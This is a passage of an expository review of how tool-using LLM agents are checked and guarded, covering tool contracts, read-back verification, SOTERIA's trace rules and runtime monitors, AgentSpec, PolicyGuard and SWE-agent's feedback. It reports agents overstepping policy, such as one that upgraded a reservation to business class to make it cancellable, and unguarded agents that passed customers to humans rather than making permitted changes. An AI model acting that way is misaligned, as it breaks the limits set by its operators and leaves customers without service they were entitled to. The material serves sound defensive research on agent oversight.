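(P held, the tool returned r, and the layer accepted r) ⇒ (Q held, and the layer updated the store by the tool's rule)

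This is close to true by definition, since the layer accepts a result only if Q holds. If the layer rejects the result, the left side is false and the step counts as safe whatever the call did. The proof has no variable for the outside state *s*. It treats the returned value as a function of the tool and the store alone, though the value a hotel tool returns also depends on the hotel's database.

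The proof does establish that a result that fails its check never enters the store. This is useful because later preconditions rely on the store, so an error there can spread through the rest of the task. But a false "confirmed" result with the right hotel, night and guest passes Q. The store then gains a `booking_id` for a booking that doesn't exist, and any tool that requires a `booking_id` becomes available.

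The opposite error, rejecting a good result, is more dangerous for calls that write. In one of the paper's worked examples, a user asks about the weather in New York. The first tool returns 72 degrees and sunny, which answers the question, but its contract also requires a humidity reading. The layer rejects the result, bars that tool for the rest of the task and calls a second weather service, which reports humidity. In this case, the mistake only adds one extra lookup.

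Suppose `book_room` books the Miramar and returns everything except the guest's number. Q fails, so the store still contains no `booking_id` and still lists the room as free. The layer moves on to `hold_room`, whose precondition passes, and R. Osei ends up with both a booking and a hold. This all happens within one turn, and the layer has discarded the first result, so the model never receives a record of the booking.

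The benchmarks would rarely expose this problem. In 85 of the 118 tasks, Luo and colleagues used Google Maps for location tasks and Yahoo Finance for finance tasks, and the tools for both look things up. The remaining 33 tasks use GitHub, where an agent may have to set up a project or merge code, and the automatic tests include checks on branches. Some of these tasks involve tracking issues, which may only require reading. ToolGate's lead over ToolChain\* on the GitHub tasks was one or two tasks for each model. The experiments are therefore reasonable evidence that contracts help agents find information, but very weak evidence about bookings or payments.

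Liu and colleagues call the test environment "largely static" and say it may not capture conditions such as network delays and changing data. These are also the conditions in which a returned value is most likely to differ from the outside state.

### Wrong and missing contracts

Someone has to write a contract for every tool, and ToolBench has thousands of tools. Liu and colleagues extracted descriptions of what the tools do from their documentation, but they don't say who or what turned those descriptions into conditions, or how often the conditions were wrong.

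Even the few contracts printed in the appendices have faults. The postcondition for a YouTube search requires a list of results in which every video has a title and an address. An empty list meets that condition, although ToolGate says postconditions catch empty results.

Another contract covers a tool that lists the files in a folder. It accepts the tool's answer only if it matches the listing already in the store. If somebody has added a file since that listing was stored, the layer will reject the correct answer and keep the outdated one.

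The consequences depend on which condition is wrong and in which direction:

| Fault | Effect | Hotel example |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strict | The layer hides a tool that the task needs | P demands a loyalty number, so guests without one can't book |
| Precondition too loose | A tool runs too early | P omits `room_free`, so the agent books before searching |
| Postcondition too strict | The layer discards a good result and tries another tool | Q demands a room number, which the hotel assigns only at check-in |
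| Postcondition too loose | A false fact enters the store | Q accepts the status "queued", and the agent buys train tickets |

For a tool with no contract at all, the layer has to choose between refusing the tool and running it unchecked.

Babu and Iyer (2026, *Contract2Tool*) measured how well language models infer contracts. They built 100 synthetic tools with known preconditions and effects, then used the inferred contracts in a filter that chose which tool to show an agent at each step. With contracts that Claude Opus 4.8 inferred from documentation, the filter showed the right tool at 84.1% of 283 steps and no tool at 7.8%. One common error involved a calendar search. Its documentation mentions a list of events, but the next tool needs an event's identifier. The filter hides that tool unless the search's contract records that the search supplies an identifier.

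When the model also received records of the state before and after each call, the filter showed the right tool at every step. This result is probably optimistic for real tools, because most of the records came from correct runs of the benchmark's own tasks, whereas real logs may omit rare uses and failures. The inferred contracts contained no tests of returned results, so the experiment did not measure how often a model would write a bad postcondition. Babu and Iyer recommend that people review the contracts of tools that send, delete, share or change things outside the agent.

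### Checking the world as well as the result

In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) define the postcondition as C(s′), a condition on the outside state *s′* after the call, whereas ToolGate uses Q(S, r). An action layer has no direct access to *s′*, so it needs evidence about that state.

The easiest evidence to obtain is a receipt, such as the booking number `B-7781`, which identifies a record that the agent or the user can look up later. But a receipt is still part of the tool's reply, and a booking site that queues requests could issue a number before the hotel has accepted the booking.

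A read-back would expose the false "confirmed" and find the real booking whose reply lacked a guest number. The query has to check the record's contents. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues warn that a query that checks only whether the record exists will pass a half-finished write, such as an invoice with no amount. Their verifiers can return "unknown" as well as true or false, which allows for records that take time to appear.

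The test used a simulator with two office workflows and hand-written verifiers. Under the heaviest faults, an agent that retried without checking produced duplicate effects in 72% of runs of one workflow and 76% of runs of the other. An agent that checked the outside state before each retry and attached an idempotency key to its calls produced them in 20% of runs of each workflow. Each setting had only 25 runs, but the difference is too large to be chance.

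A read-back can miss errors, as in the workflow that required the agent to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. Under the heaviest faults, the checking agent scored 100% for task success even though a fifth of its runs contained a duplicate effect. The published postcondition tests the account's status and activation date, but not the number of messages.

Counting requires a comparison of the states before and after the call, as in Meyer's postconditions that refer to old values. Let B be the guest's bookings before the call and B′ the bookings afterwards. The stronger postcondition for `book_room` is

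B′ = B ∪ {b}, where b is not in B and has the right hotel, night and guest.

This check fails if the call created two bookings, created none or cancelled an old one. It needs two extra queries per call and compares only what they return, so it would miss a booking under `G-2291`. It can also fail when the agent did nothing wrong, for instance if R. Osei's assistant books another room at the same moment. The receipt number then shows which of the two new bookings came from the agent's call.

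ToolGate's loop would need one more change to use this evidence. It currently moves straight to the next candidate tool when a postcondition fails, which is harmless for a weather report. For a write, such as a room booking, the layer should record that the call ran and that its outcome is unknown. It should then make no other call that could book a room until a read-back shows whether the first one did.

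## SOTERIA: rules that span several tool calls

ToolGate tests each call against a store of facts, which works for a condition such as "the room is free". Many company rules instead concern the order of calls. An airline may require its agent to check a reservation before cancelling it, and the call `cancel_reservation("RES123")` is identical whether or not the agent has made that check. SOTERIA, a research system from Princeton University and the software company Snowflake, enforces such rules. It tries to prove that a plan obeys them before the agent calls any tool, then checks every call the agent proposes (He, Desai and colleagues, *SOTERIA*, 2026).

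The main example is the airline in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written policy. The policy warns twice that the booking system doesn't check whether a cancellation is allowed, as *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out. If an agent requests a forbidden cancellation, the system carries it out.

### Rules about earlier calls

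*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) proves that a guard cannot enforce every rule if it sees only the proposed call. Suppose the policy permits a call after one history and forbids the same call after another. The guard sees the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer and will get one case wrong, however capable it is.

SOTERIA's rules therefore apply to the trace, the ordered record of calls, arguments and results. One airline rule is that the agent must check that no flight in a reservation has departed before cancelling it:

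∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.rid = c.rid ∧ c′.result = true

Every call *c* that cancels a reservation must come after a call *c′* that checked the same reservation and found no departed flights. The symbol ≺ means "happened before", and `rid` is the reservation's identifier. An agent would break the rule by checking only after cancelling, checking only a different reservation, or cancelling despite finding a departed flight.

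A second formula covers refunds:

∀c: Refund. ∃c′: GetReservation. c′.result ⇝ c.amount ∧ c′.rid = c.rid

The arrow ⇝ means that the refund amount depends on data from the lookup, so an amount that the model invented would fail. But the arrow records only where a value came from, so an agent that looked up the fare and doubled it would pass. The paper uses this formula to illustrate the notation, and it is not among the 24 airline rules in the experiments.

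Rules over traces can also protect against instructions hidden in documents. Invariant Labs published an example rule that raises an alarm if an agent reads a Google document and later sends a Slack message with link previews, which could leak data.

A trace rule relies on the results of earlier calls, which may be out of date. The airline formula tests whether an earlier call returned "true", so if the plane departs between that check and the cancellation, the cancellation still passes. An action layer can reduce this risk by querying the database itself when the agent proposes the call. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system whose rules can require an earlier call and can also look up current facts, such as who owns an order.

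### From policy text to a plan

He and colleagues had a language model draft a contract for each tool and a set of trace rules from the policy text and the tool definitions. They corrected the draft by hand and checked, clause by clause, that every policy rule on state-changing calls that could be expressed over a trace had at least one formula. The work took a few hours per benchmark.

When a customer makes a request, a planner model writes a plan as a guarded transition system. This is a graph whose nodes are stages of the task and whose edges are tool calls or other steps. A guard is a condition that decides which edge the agent may take. Here is a faulty plan for cancelling a reservation, in shortened notation:

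```
LOOKUP:       resv = get_reservation(rid)        -> CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE:    hrs = hours_since(resv.created)    -> CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES:  if hrs <= 24                       -> DO_CANCEL
              otherwise                          -> NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL:    cancel_reservation(rid, reason)    -> DONE
```

The plan finds the reservation, works out how long ago the customer booked, and cancels only within 24 hours of booking. It does not check whether a flight has departed.

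### How the verifier rejects the plan

SOTERIA translates the plan into conditions, which the program Dafny tries to prove automatically. Hoare's kind of proof is feasible here because a plan, unlike the airline's own code, can be inspected and has a fixed form.

For each stage *s*, SOTERIA builds a formula Σ(s) that describes everything known when the plan gets there. It combines the guards along the way with the postconditions of the tools called so far. At `DO_CANCEL`, for example, Σ includes hrs ≤ 24. Dafny then tries to prove three things:

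- **Every call meets its precondition.** For a call to tool *a* with arguments *v* under guard *g*, the condition is Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P_a(v).
- **The plan can't get stuck.** Every stage must be reachable, and at least one guard must hold there: Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ. The faulty plan passes, since `hrs` is either at most 24 or more than 24.
- **Every path obeys the trace rules.** This is where the plan fails.

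To test the trace rules, SOTERIA adds bookkeeping that exists only in the proof. A counter numbers the steps, a log for each relevant tool records its calls, and a map tracks which results contributed to each variable. The cancellation rule then becomes a statement about two logs, which must hold wherever the plan can end:

for every entry i in L_cancel, there is an entry j in L_flown such that

L_flown[j].step < L_cancel[i].step,

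L_flown[j].rid = L_cancel[i].rid, and

L_flown[j].result = true.

On the path to `NOT_PERMITTED`, the agent cancels nothing, so L_cancel is empty and the statement is trivially true. On the path to `DONE`, L_cancel has one entry and L_flown has none, so no suitable *j* exists and Dafny reports an error.

SOTERIA returns the error to the planner and identifies the broken rule. The repaired plan adds a stage, `CHECK_FLOWN`, between the lookup and the age check, and has to branch on the answer. If the plan called the tool but continued regardless of the answer, Dafny would reject it again because the answer could be "false".

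The planner may retry eight times. It can also use sub-plans, which are ready-made procedures for jobs such as cancellations or refunds. SOTERIA verifies each sub-plan separately and then treats it like a tool with its own contract. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed with sub-plans and 38 of 60 without them. If no plan passes, SOTERIA uses the best partly verified one and warns the model about the unproven rules.

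The proof assumes that the tool contracts are accurate. If `check_no_flown` returned "true" for a flight that had already left, a verified plan would still cancel the reservation. SOTERIA rejects plans with loops because its encoding requires a finite sequence of stages.

### Checking calls at run time

A second model, the executor, carries out the plan and may deviate from it. Before each call, a monitor adds the proposed call, without a result, to a copy of the trace and tests the relevant rules. Suppose the executor looks up RES123 and immediately tries to cancel it. The monitor finds no earlier departure check, so it blocks the call and instructs the executor to call `check_no_flown` first. After that check returns "true", the executor proposes the cancellation again and the monitor allows it.

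After a call, the monitor checks the tool's postcondition. If the postcondition doesn't hold, SOTERIA stops the whole run, because the failure means that the contracts behind the proof are wrong. ToolGate tries another tool instead. Stopping the run prevents a second write, but SOTERIA doesn't examine the first one.

A timeout is riskier because SOTERIA returns the error and lets the executor retry, but its trace contains only calls that returned a result. A booking whose reply was lost would therefore be missing from the history that the rules depend on. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that records each call before running it, so it can block a repeat of a single-use operation whose outcome is unknown.

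Some rules require a later call, such as reading a file back after writing it. The monitor can't enforce these by blocking the write, because the write has to come first. A verified plan includes the later step on every successful path, and the monitor checks for missing steps when the task ends.

### What happens after a block

SOTERIA gives the executor the rest of the plan as a flowchart and shortens it as results arrive. If the age check returns 26 hours, SOTERIA removes the cancellation branch and leaves only the refusal. After a blocked call, the executor can look in the flowchart for its next step.

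By default the flowchart is only guidance. If a customer also asks about another reservation, the executor can look it up even though the plan has no such step. In a strict mode for high-stakes work, SOTERIA blocks every call outside the plan, including this harmless lookup.

AgentSpec, from Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, enforces rules without a plan. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. The cancellation rule might look like this:

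```
rule @check_before_cancel
trigger cancel_reservation
check   !flown_check_passed
enforce llm_self_examine
end
```

The trigger is a proposed cancellation. The condition is a Python function that a developer or a language model writes, and AgentSpec applies the response if the condition is true. It can stop the agent, ask the user, run a predefined action or, as here, tell the model which rule it broke and let it choose a new action. In tests with a simulated household robot, Wang and colleagues' rules prevented every hazardous task, and the completion rate for safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Testing a condition took less than three milliseconds on average.

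Even with self-examination, the model has to work out for itself how to finish the task. AgentSpec's rules also typically respond only when unsafe behaviour is imminent, as Wang and Sun (2025) argue in *Pro2Guard*. Pro2Guard instead intervenes earlier, using a probabilistic model of the agent's behaviour.

Other studies suggest that the feedback a model gets after a refusal matters. Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models with bare denials and with denials that stated the broken rule and gave a hint. The agents later completed 34 of the blocked actions after bare denials and 48 after denials with hints. Average task success was 72.7% without a guard, 68.9% with bare denials and 70.9% with hints.

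The difference was larger in the PolicyGuard study, which also tested ToolGuard, a set of Python checks with fixed error messages. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all four attempts on 50% of the 26 airline tasks that required a change to a booking. That figure fell to 19% with ToolGuard and rose to 58% with PolicyGuard, which uses a second model to read the conversation and explain the missing step. Access to the conversation probably accounts for some of the gap between the two guards, since it lets PolicyGuard make better decisions as well as write better messages.

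Guiding the agent before a call has to be blocked can help even more. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) turns each policy into a workflow graph and uses a model to give the agent its next step after every customer message. On telephone-support tasks, where the order of troubleshooting steps matters, GPT-5.4 succeeded in all four attempts on 61% of tasks with PolicyGuide, compared with 20% under PolicyGuard and 19% unguarded. On airline tasks, where few requirements depend on order, the lead over PolicyGuard was only four points. PolicyGuide doesn't guarantee compliance, because it blocks only one unauthorised change per customer message. If the agent immediately repeats the call, the call goes through.

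### Results

He and colleagues tested SOTERIA on 207 tasks: 50 from the airline, 114 from an online shop in the same benchmark, and 43 from Toolathlon, which involves long jobs with files and other software. The four baselines were an unguarded agent, AgentSpec, NeMo Guardrails (a second model judges each call) and Agent Behavioral Contracts (another rule-based monitor). A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. These are the success rates in percent, with the best baseline first:

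| Model | Airline | Shop | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 → 60.0 | 20.2 → 35.1 | 2.3 → 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 → 62.0 | 38.6 → 45.6 | 2.3 → 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 → 70.0 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 4.7 → 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 → 88.0 | 46.5 → 90.4 | 11.6 → 18.6 |

He and colleagues report that SOTERIA broke no rules in any of these tests, while no baseline exceeded 93% conformance. On average, SOTERIA's success rate was 1.7 times that of the best baseline.

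The Toolathlon figures depend heavily on the definition of success. Opus completed 30.2% of the tasks without a guard and 18.6% with SOTERIA. Excluding runs that broke a rule lowers the unguarded figure to 11.6%. The rules include listing the folder before writing a file, so someone who only wanted the finished file might prefer the unguarded agent.

In the shop tasks, unguarded Opus often gathered all the necessary information but then passed the customer to a human. It made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, compared with 100% with SOTERIA. Much of this gain came from completing the job rather than preventing violations, because the plan specified which call to make.

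The baselines may also have been unusually weak. Unguarded Opus completed 64% of the airline tasks, but unguarded Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, averaged 81.5% on the same benchmark in the PolicyGuard study. He and colleagues set the models to low reasoning effort where they could and used the same model to play the customer, whereas Kang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the customer. Either difference could have affected the scores.

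The ablations added one part of SOTERIA at a time on the airline tasks. Each cell gives the success rate and then conformance, in percent:

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44, 74 | 32, 54 |
| With verification | 46, 80 | 32, 56 |
| With sub-plans | 50, 80 | 38, 58 |
| With the monitor | 60, 100 | 62, 100 |

Verification alone gained one task with GPT and none with Gemini. The monitor added more than the other parts combined, and it is the only part that guarantees conformance. But every version with the monitor also had a plan, so the ablations can't show how much the plan helps after the monitor blocks a call.

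AgentSpec is the closest alternative to SOTERIA, and the gap between them was smaller in a repeated test. Over five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, SOTERIA averaged 50.8% success and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. SOTERIA had only three planning retries in that test instead of eight. The larger gaps with other models come from single runs.

AgentSpec's violations are also hard to interpret. When He and colleagues translated their rules into AgentSpec's format, its conformance on airline tasks with Haiku was only 62%. But AgentSpec's conditions can be Python functions that read the earlier calls, so they should be able to express most of SOTERIA's rules, and the violations may result more from the translation than from any limit of AgentSpec. Perfect conformance doesn't require a verified plan either, since Agent-C also reached 100% on an earlier version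 of the benchmark by making the model generate a new call whenever the proposed one broke a rule.

SOTERIA writes a new plan after each customer message, which makes conversations expensive. With GPT-5.4-mini, an airline task cost $0.125 under SOTERIA and $0.032 under AgentSpec. With Opus, the costs were $0.80 and $0.34. The median planning time per message was between 0.4 and 2.7 seconds, depending on the model. On Toolathlon, which needs only one plan per task, SOTERIA with Opus cost less than half as much as any baseline.

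### Do the rules match the policy?

The monitor blocks every call that breaks a formula, and He and colleagues used the same formulas to measure conformance. A score of 100% therefore confirms that the monitor works, but not that the formulas state the policy correctly. He and colleagues also corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results.

Comparing the printed airline rules with the policy turns up several gaps:

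| Written policy | Rule in SOTERIA | What can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance permits cancellation only for covered reasons, such as illness | The reservation has insurance | An insured customer cancels after a change of plans |
| Compensation is $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one | Either amount, for either problem | $100 per passenger for a delay |
| The customer must say "yes" before any change | None | A cancellation that the customer never confirmed |

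The 24 rules also don't forbid a workaround that He and colleagues say the policy doesn't permit. In their example, an unguarded agent upgraded a reservation to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, then cancelled it. An agent that upgraded the reservation, looked it up again and ran the departure check could pass all the rules.

The rules can also be too strict. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists the benchmark's standard airline tools, and `check_no_flown` isn't among them, so He and colleagues appear to have added it. An agent that worked out from the dates that no flight had departed would still break the rule if it cancelled without calling that tool. Some of the baselines' violations may therefore be legitimate cancellations that skipped the required call.

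A deeper reason the confirmation rule is missing is that SOTERIA's trace contains tool calls but not the conversation. The airline policy, as reproduced in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025), tells the agent to list the details of a change and get an explicit "yes". Kang and colleagues divided the policy into 43 requirements and classified 19 as depending on the conversation. These include asking whether the customer wants insurance and not offering compensation unprompted.

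Turning a conversation into a recorded event can close part of this gap. In LeanGuard's design, the customer confirms the exact change on a trusted screen, and the confirmation can be used only once. This seems worthwhile, because 338 of the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped on the benchmark were changes the customer had not confirmed. Compliance with a ban on subjective recommendations is harder to record this way, because somebody has to judge the agent's words.

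Language models can speed up rule writing, but their drafts contain errors. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, a model wrote 16 airline rules in a single call, and they gave the right answer in 32 of 33 hand-written tests. Kang and colleagues audited a longer model-written checklist against their 43 requirements. It covered 34 exactly and 8 partly, and omitted the ban on changing cabin class after a flight departs. It also listed three free bags instead of four for some customers. For AgentSpec, OpenAI's o1 model wrote a rule against dangerous pouring that banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

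People make such mistakes too. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Kamath and colleagues call their formula for this rule a faithful translation, but as printed it only tests whether the payment identifier contains "gift_card", not whether the card already belongs to the customer.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) has a reviewer check separately whether every requirement has a rule and whether every rule matches its requirement. For the second check, a model describes each formula in plain language without seeing the original text, and the system compares that description with the original. This method might have caught the error in SOTERIA's insurance rule, since "the customer has insurance" is clearly broader than "the insurance covers the reason".

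An airline could easily spare a few hours of checking per benchmark, but it would have to repeat some of that work whenever the policy or a tool changed. It would also need a measure of compliance that doesn't rely on its own formulas. Sankar and colleagues tried one by asking a language model to judge the agents' calls against the written policy. The judge flagged 9.7% of unguarded conversations. With LeanGuard running, no call broke a formal rule, yet the judge still flagged 5.6% of conversations when denials were bare and 6.5% when they came with hints. These rates are approximate because the judge also makes mistakes.

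## SWE-agent: what the model is told after it acts

Studies of policy guards found that an agent whose call is refused does better if the refusal includes a hint. SWE-agent, a coding agent from Princeton University, applies the same idea to every action. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) kept the language model fixed and changed only its interface, meaning the commands it could use and the text it received after each one.

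SWE-agent's tasks came from SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real issues from 12 Python projects. The agent gets the text of an issue and the project's code, and must change the code so that the project's tests pass. With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 12.5% of the full set and 18% of SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 self-contained bug fixes. Current models score far higher, but few later studies examine the parts of an interface in as much detail.

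Robotics researchers had already given language models this kind of feedback. In *Inner Monologue* (2022), a model plans a robot's steps and receives text from a success detector, which reports whether the last action worked, and a scene description, which lists the objects in view. If the robot drops a can, the planner can order another attempt, whereas a planner without feedback would move on to the next step. Feedback helped the robots complete more instructions in tabletop tasks and in a real kitchen. But a false report from the detector would mislead the planner.

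### The edit command

In an ordinary shell, a model can change a file with a command such as `sed`, which normally prints nothing after changing a file. The model needs a second command to find out what happened. SWE-agent's `edit` command combines the change, a check and a read-back:

1. The model gives a range of lines in the open file and the text to replace them.
2. The command makes the change and runs Flake8, a program that finds errors in Python code without running it. SWE-agent has it look for only a few kinds of error, including invalid syntax, bad indentation and undefined names.
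3. If Flake8 finds nothing, the command keeps the change and displays the new lines with the code around them.
4. If Flake8 finds an error, the command restores the old file and returns an error message.

The postcondition is that the file contains none of the listed errors. Restoring the file fully undoes the edit, because the agent works in its own container, where nobody else has seen the edit or built on it.

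The check works properly only if the file had no such errors to begin with, which Yang and colleagues confirmed for their benchmark. If a file already contained an error, the command would reject every edit that didn't fix it, even an edit to a different part of the file.

The check also restricts the order in which the model can make some edits. If the model deletes an argument from a function's signature while the body still uses it, Flake8 reports an undefined name. The model has to remove the uses first or change everything in one edit.

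### A failed edit and its correction

One of the published runs concerns Django, a framework for building websites. Django's administration pages show a user's password field as plain text, but the field's label contains a `for` attribute, which should point to an input box. The agent found the class that defines the field and tried to give it a method for building its own label. In shortened form:

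```
edit 54:60
class ReadOnlyPasswordHashField(forms.Field):
    ...
    def label_tag(self, ...):
        ...
        return format_html(..., format_html_join(...), contents)
end_of_edit
```

The file didn't import `format_html` or `format_html_join`, so the command undid the edit. The model received an observation with this structure:

```
ERRORS:
- F821 undefined name 'format_html'
- F821 undefined name 'format_html_join'

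[the lines as the edit would have left them]
[the original lines]
[a notice that the edit was not applied,
 and a warning not to repeat it]
```

In its next turn, the model identified that both functions needed to be imported. It resubmitted the edit with an import line above the class and a simpler version of the method. Flake8 found no errors this time, and the command displayed the updated file.

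The correction took one turn, but the agent still failed the task. It submitted the change without testing it, reasoning that it couldn't run a Django server in that environment. The right fix was to override a different method, `id_for_label`, on the widget that displays the field. The new import also ended up in the middle of the file and included a function that the simpler method no longer used. Flake8 can report both problems, but SWE-agent hadn't enabled those checks.

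With GPT-4 Turbo, 1,185 of the 2,294 runs had at least one failed edit. An attempt at editing had a 90.5% chance of eventually producing a valid edit, but the chance fell to 57.2% after one failure. Part of this drop is probably because hard edits are likely to fail more than once.

The model failed an average of 2.2 times in a row before recovering, and 5.6 times before giving up and doing something else. An action layer could count consecutive failures and change its response after three or four, for example by reopening the file or asking a person, because another message of the same kind is unlikely to help.

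### What each part of the interface contributed

Yang and colleagues removed or changed one part of the interface at a time and ran GPT-4 Turbo on the 300 Lite tasks:

| Version | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent | 18.0 |
| `edit` command without the error check | 15.0 |
| No `edit` command | 10.3 |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0 |
| No special search commands | 15.7 |
| File view of 30 lines instead of 100 | 14.3 |
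| Whole file shown | 12.7 |
| All past observations kept in full | 15.0 |
| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3 |

Removing the error check lowered the score by three percentage points, or nine tasks. Six runs of the full system scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, so the drop is probably more than chance variation. But the ablation removed both the rollback and the error message, so it can't show which of the two helped. The `edit` command as a whole made a larger difference, partly because the shell's alternatives are awkward for multi-line changes.

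More feedback sometimes made agents perform worse. SWE-agent's normal search lists the matching files and the number of matches in each. The alternative showed one match at a time, as a text editor does for a person. Agents using it tended to step through every match until they had used up their budget or context, and they solved fewer tasks than agents with no special search commands.

Yang and colleagues report that SWE-agent has a 10.7-point advantage over a plain shell agent, but that shell agent had no worked example in its prompt. With an example, the shell agent solved 11% of the tasks, which reduces the gap to seven points.

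### Truncated, stale and misleading observations

The published runs also show how a poor observation can lead to a wrong next step.

SWE-agent shows at most 100 lines of a file at once. In a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the agent was looking for the code behind the `kind` attribute of the `Derivative` class. It found the class in a file of 3,389 lines and scrolled down, one window at a time, until it ran out of money. The class inherited `kind` from elsewhere, and the solution was to add a new definition. No single window could show that the definition was missing. Searching the file for "kind" would have cost much less, and the viewer could have displayed a suggestion to search after the third or fourth scroll.

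An observation can also be false. In a task from Pylint, which checks Python code, the agent searched the project for `--notes`. SWE-agent passed the text to the search program `grep`, which treated it as an option and stopped with an error. The search command then reported no matches, although no search had taken place. Its output also included `grep`'s error message. The model responded to the message by repeating the same command, which failed again, and then searching for `notes`, which had 24 matches. If the tool had hidden the error message to keep its output tidy, the model would have had good reason to conclude that the text didn't exist.

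Old observations can also confuse the model, because after several edits the context contains several versions of the same lines and only one matches the file. SWE-agent therefore replaces each observation older than the last five with a line such as "Old output omitted (101 lines)". A rejected edit is particularly confusing because its text is more recent in the context than the text actually in the file. Yang and colleagues found that models sometimes based their next edit on the rejected version, so the error message repeats the original lines.

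When a command such as `rm` succeeded without printing anything, models often ran further commands to check whether it had worked. SWE-agent now returns a message stating that the command succeeded and produced no output.

### What stronger models can do without

In 2025 the SWE-agent team released mini-swe-agent, a much smaller agent whose only tool is the Bash shell. It has no `edit` command, file viewer or special search. Its developers write that much of their earlier interface work is no longer necessary because models have improved. They report a score above 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks checked by people for clarity and fairness.

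Newer models solve almost all of that benchmark's tasks with the same simple agent. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard last updated on 1 September, Claude Opus 5 solved 97.0% of the tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.2%. The tasks differ from those in SWE-bench Lite, so these scores can't be compared directly with the 18% from 2024. Still, a special editor can hardly be essential for this work, since models now complete it without one.

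A shell agent is still a closed loop, and the SWE-bench maintainers describe mini-swe-agent as a simple ReAct loop. Much of what a shell prints is already good feedback. A Python traceback gives the file and line where a program failed, and a test usually prints the expected value beside the actual one. A strong model can run these checks itself, so it no longer needs an `edit` command that runs one automatically. A hotel's booking tool has no compiler or test suite to provide such feedback, so its developer has to supply the equivalent. The success of mini-swe-agent is therefore weaker evidence about tools outside programming.

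The harness also continues to affect some scores. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compared the same models in a bare terminal and in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, on another set of programming tasks:

| Model | Bare terminal (%) | Codex CLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3 | 50.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4 | 52.1 |

The two smaller models gained 12 to 15 points and the largest about four. The older GPT-5 gained 25. This fits the idea that weaker models depend more on their interface. But Codex CLI differs from a bare terminal in many ways besides feedback, and OpenAI may have trained its models to use it. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 roughly matched or exceeded Anthropic's published results when run in the bare terminal.

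Long observations still use many tokens, even with better models. On the Vals AI leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 used an average of 1.09 million tokens per task. A plain shell also doesn't undo bad changes, which was the `edit` command's other function. This matters little in a disposable copy of a project, where the agent can fix its mistakes before submitting, but it matters more when a command reaches a live system.

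### Recovering when a tool reports an error

Coding agents mostly have to correct their own mistakes, but an agent that uses other people's services also has to cope with tools that fail for reasons unrelated to what it did. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolMaze, a benchmark that deliberately causes such failures. It has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools, and runs each task once without faults and four times with faults, using a different kind of fault each time.

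An open fault returns an error such as HTTP 404, while a silent fault returns a plausible but wrong result. Either kind may be temporary, affecting only the first call to a tool, or permanent, affecting every call. The agent must retry after a temporary fault. After a permanent one, it must switch to an equivalent tool, or stop if there is none.

The table gives success rates, in percent, for four of the nine models. The figure before each arrow is for a standard prompt, and the figure after it is for a prompt that warned of tool failures and outlined ways to recover.

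| Model | No fault | Temporary error | Permanent error | Wrong result, first call only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 → 75.5 | 27.0 → 39.5 | 5.8 → 27.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 59.8 → 65.3 | 30.0 → 42.5 | 6.8 → 43.3 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 56.5 | 36.5 → 44.3 | 22.8 → 25.3 | 9.5 → 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0 | 42.3 → 48.8 | 18.8 → 24.0 | 3.3 → 9.5 |

With the warning, Sonnet did almost as well after a temporary error as it did without any fault, so it could evidently retry but often didn't unless prompted. Permanent errors were harder for every model, since finding another route takes more planning than repeating a call. Silent faults were the worst, because the observation contained no sign of a problem.

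Some of the failures to retry may have been reasonable. Zhu and colleagues give 404 as an example of both temporary and permanent errors. On the web, 404 means that the server can't find the requested item, which suggests that retrying is pointless. If two faults produce the same message but need opposite responses, the model can only guess or experiment.

ToolMaze's harness could also mislead the models. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports that models sometimes wrote several tool calls in one reply. The harness ran only the first but kept the whole reply in the history, so a model could later assume that all of them had run. The paper's experiments kept each reply only up to its first call. The harness may therefore have caused some of the failures in the original results, though it isn't clear how many.

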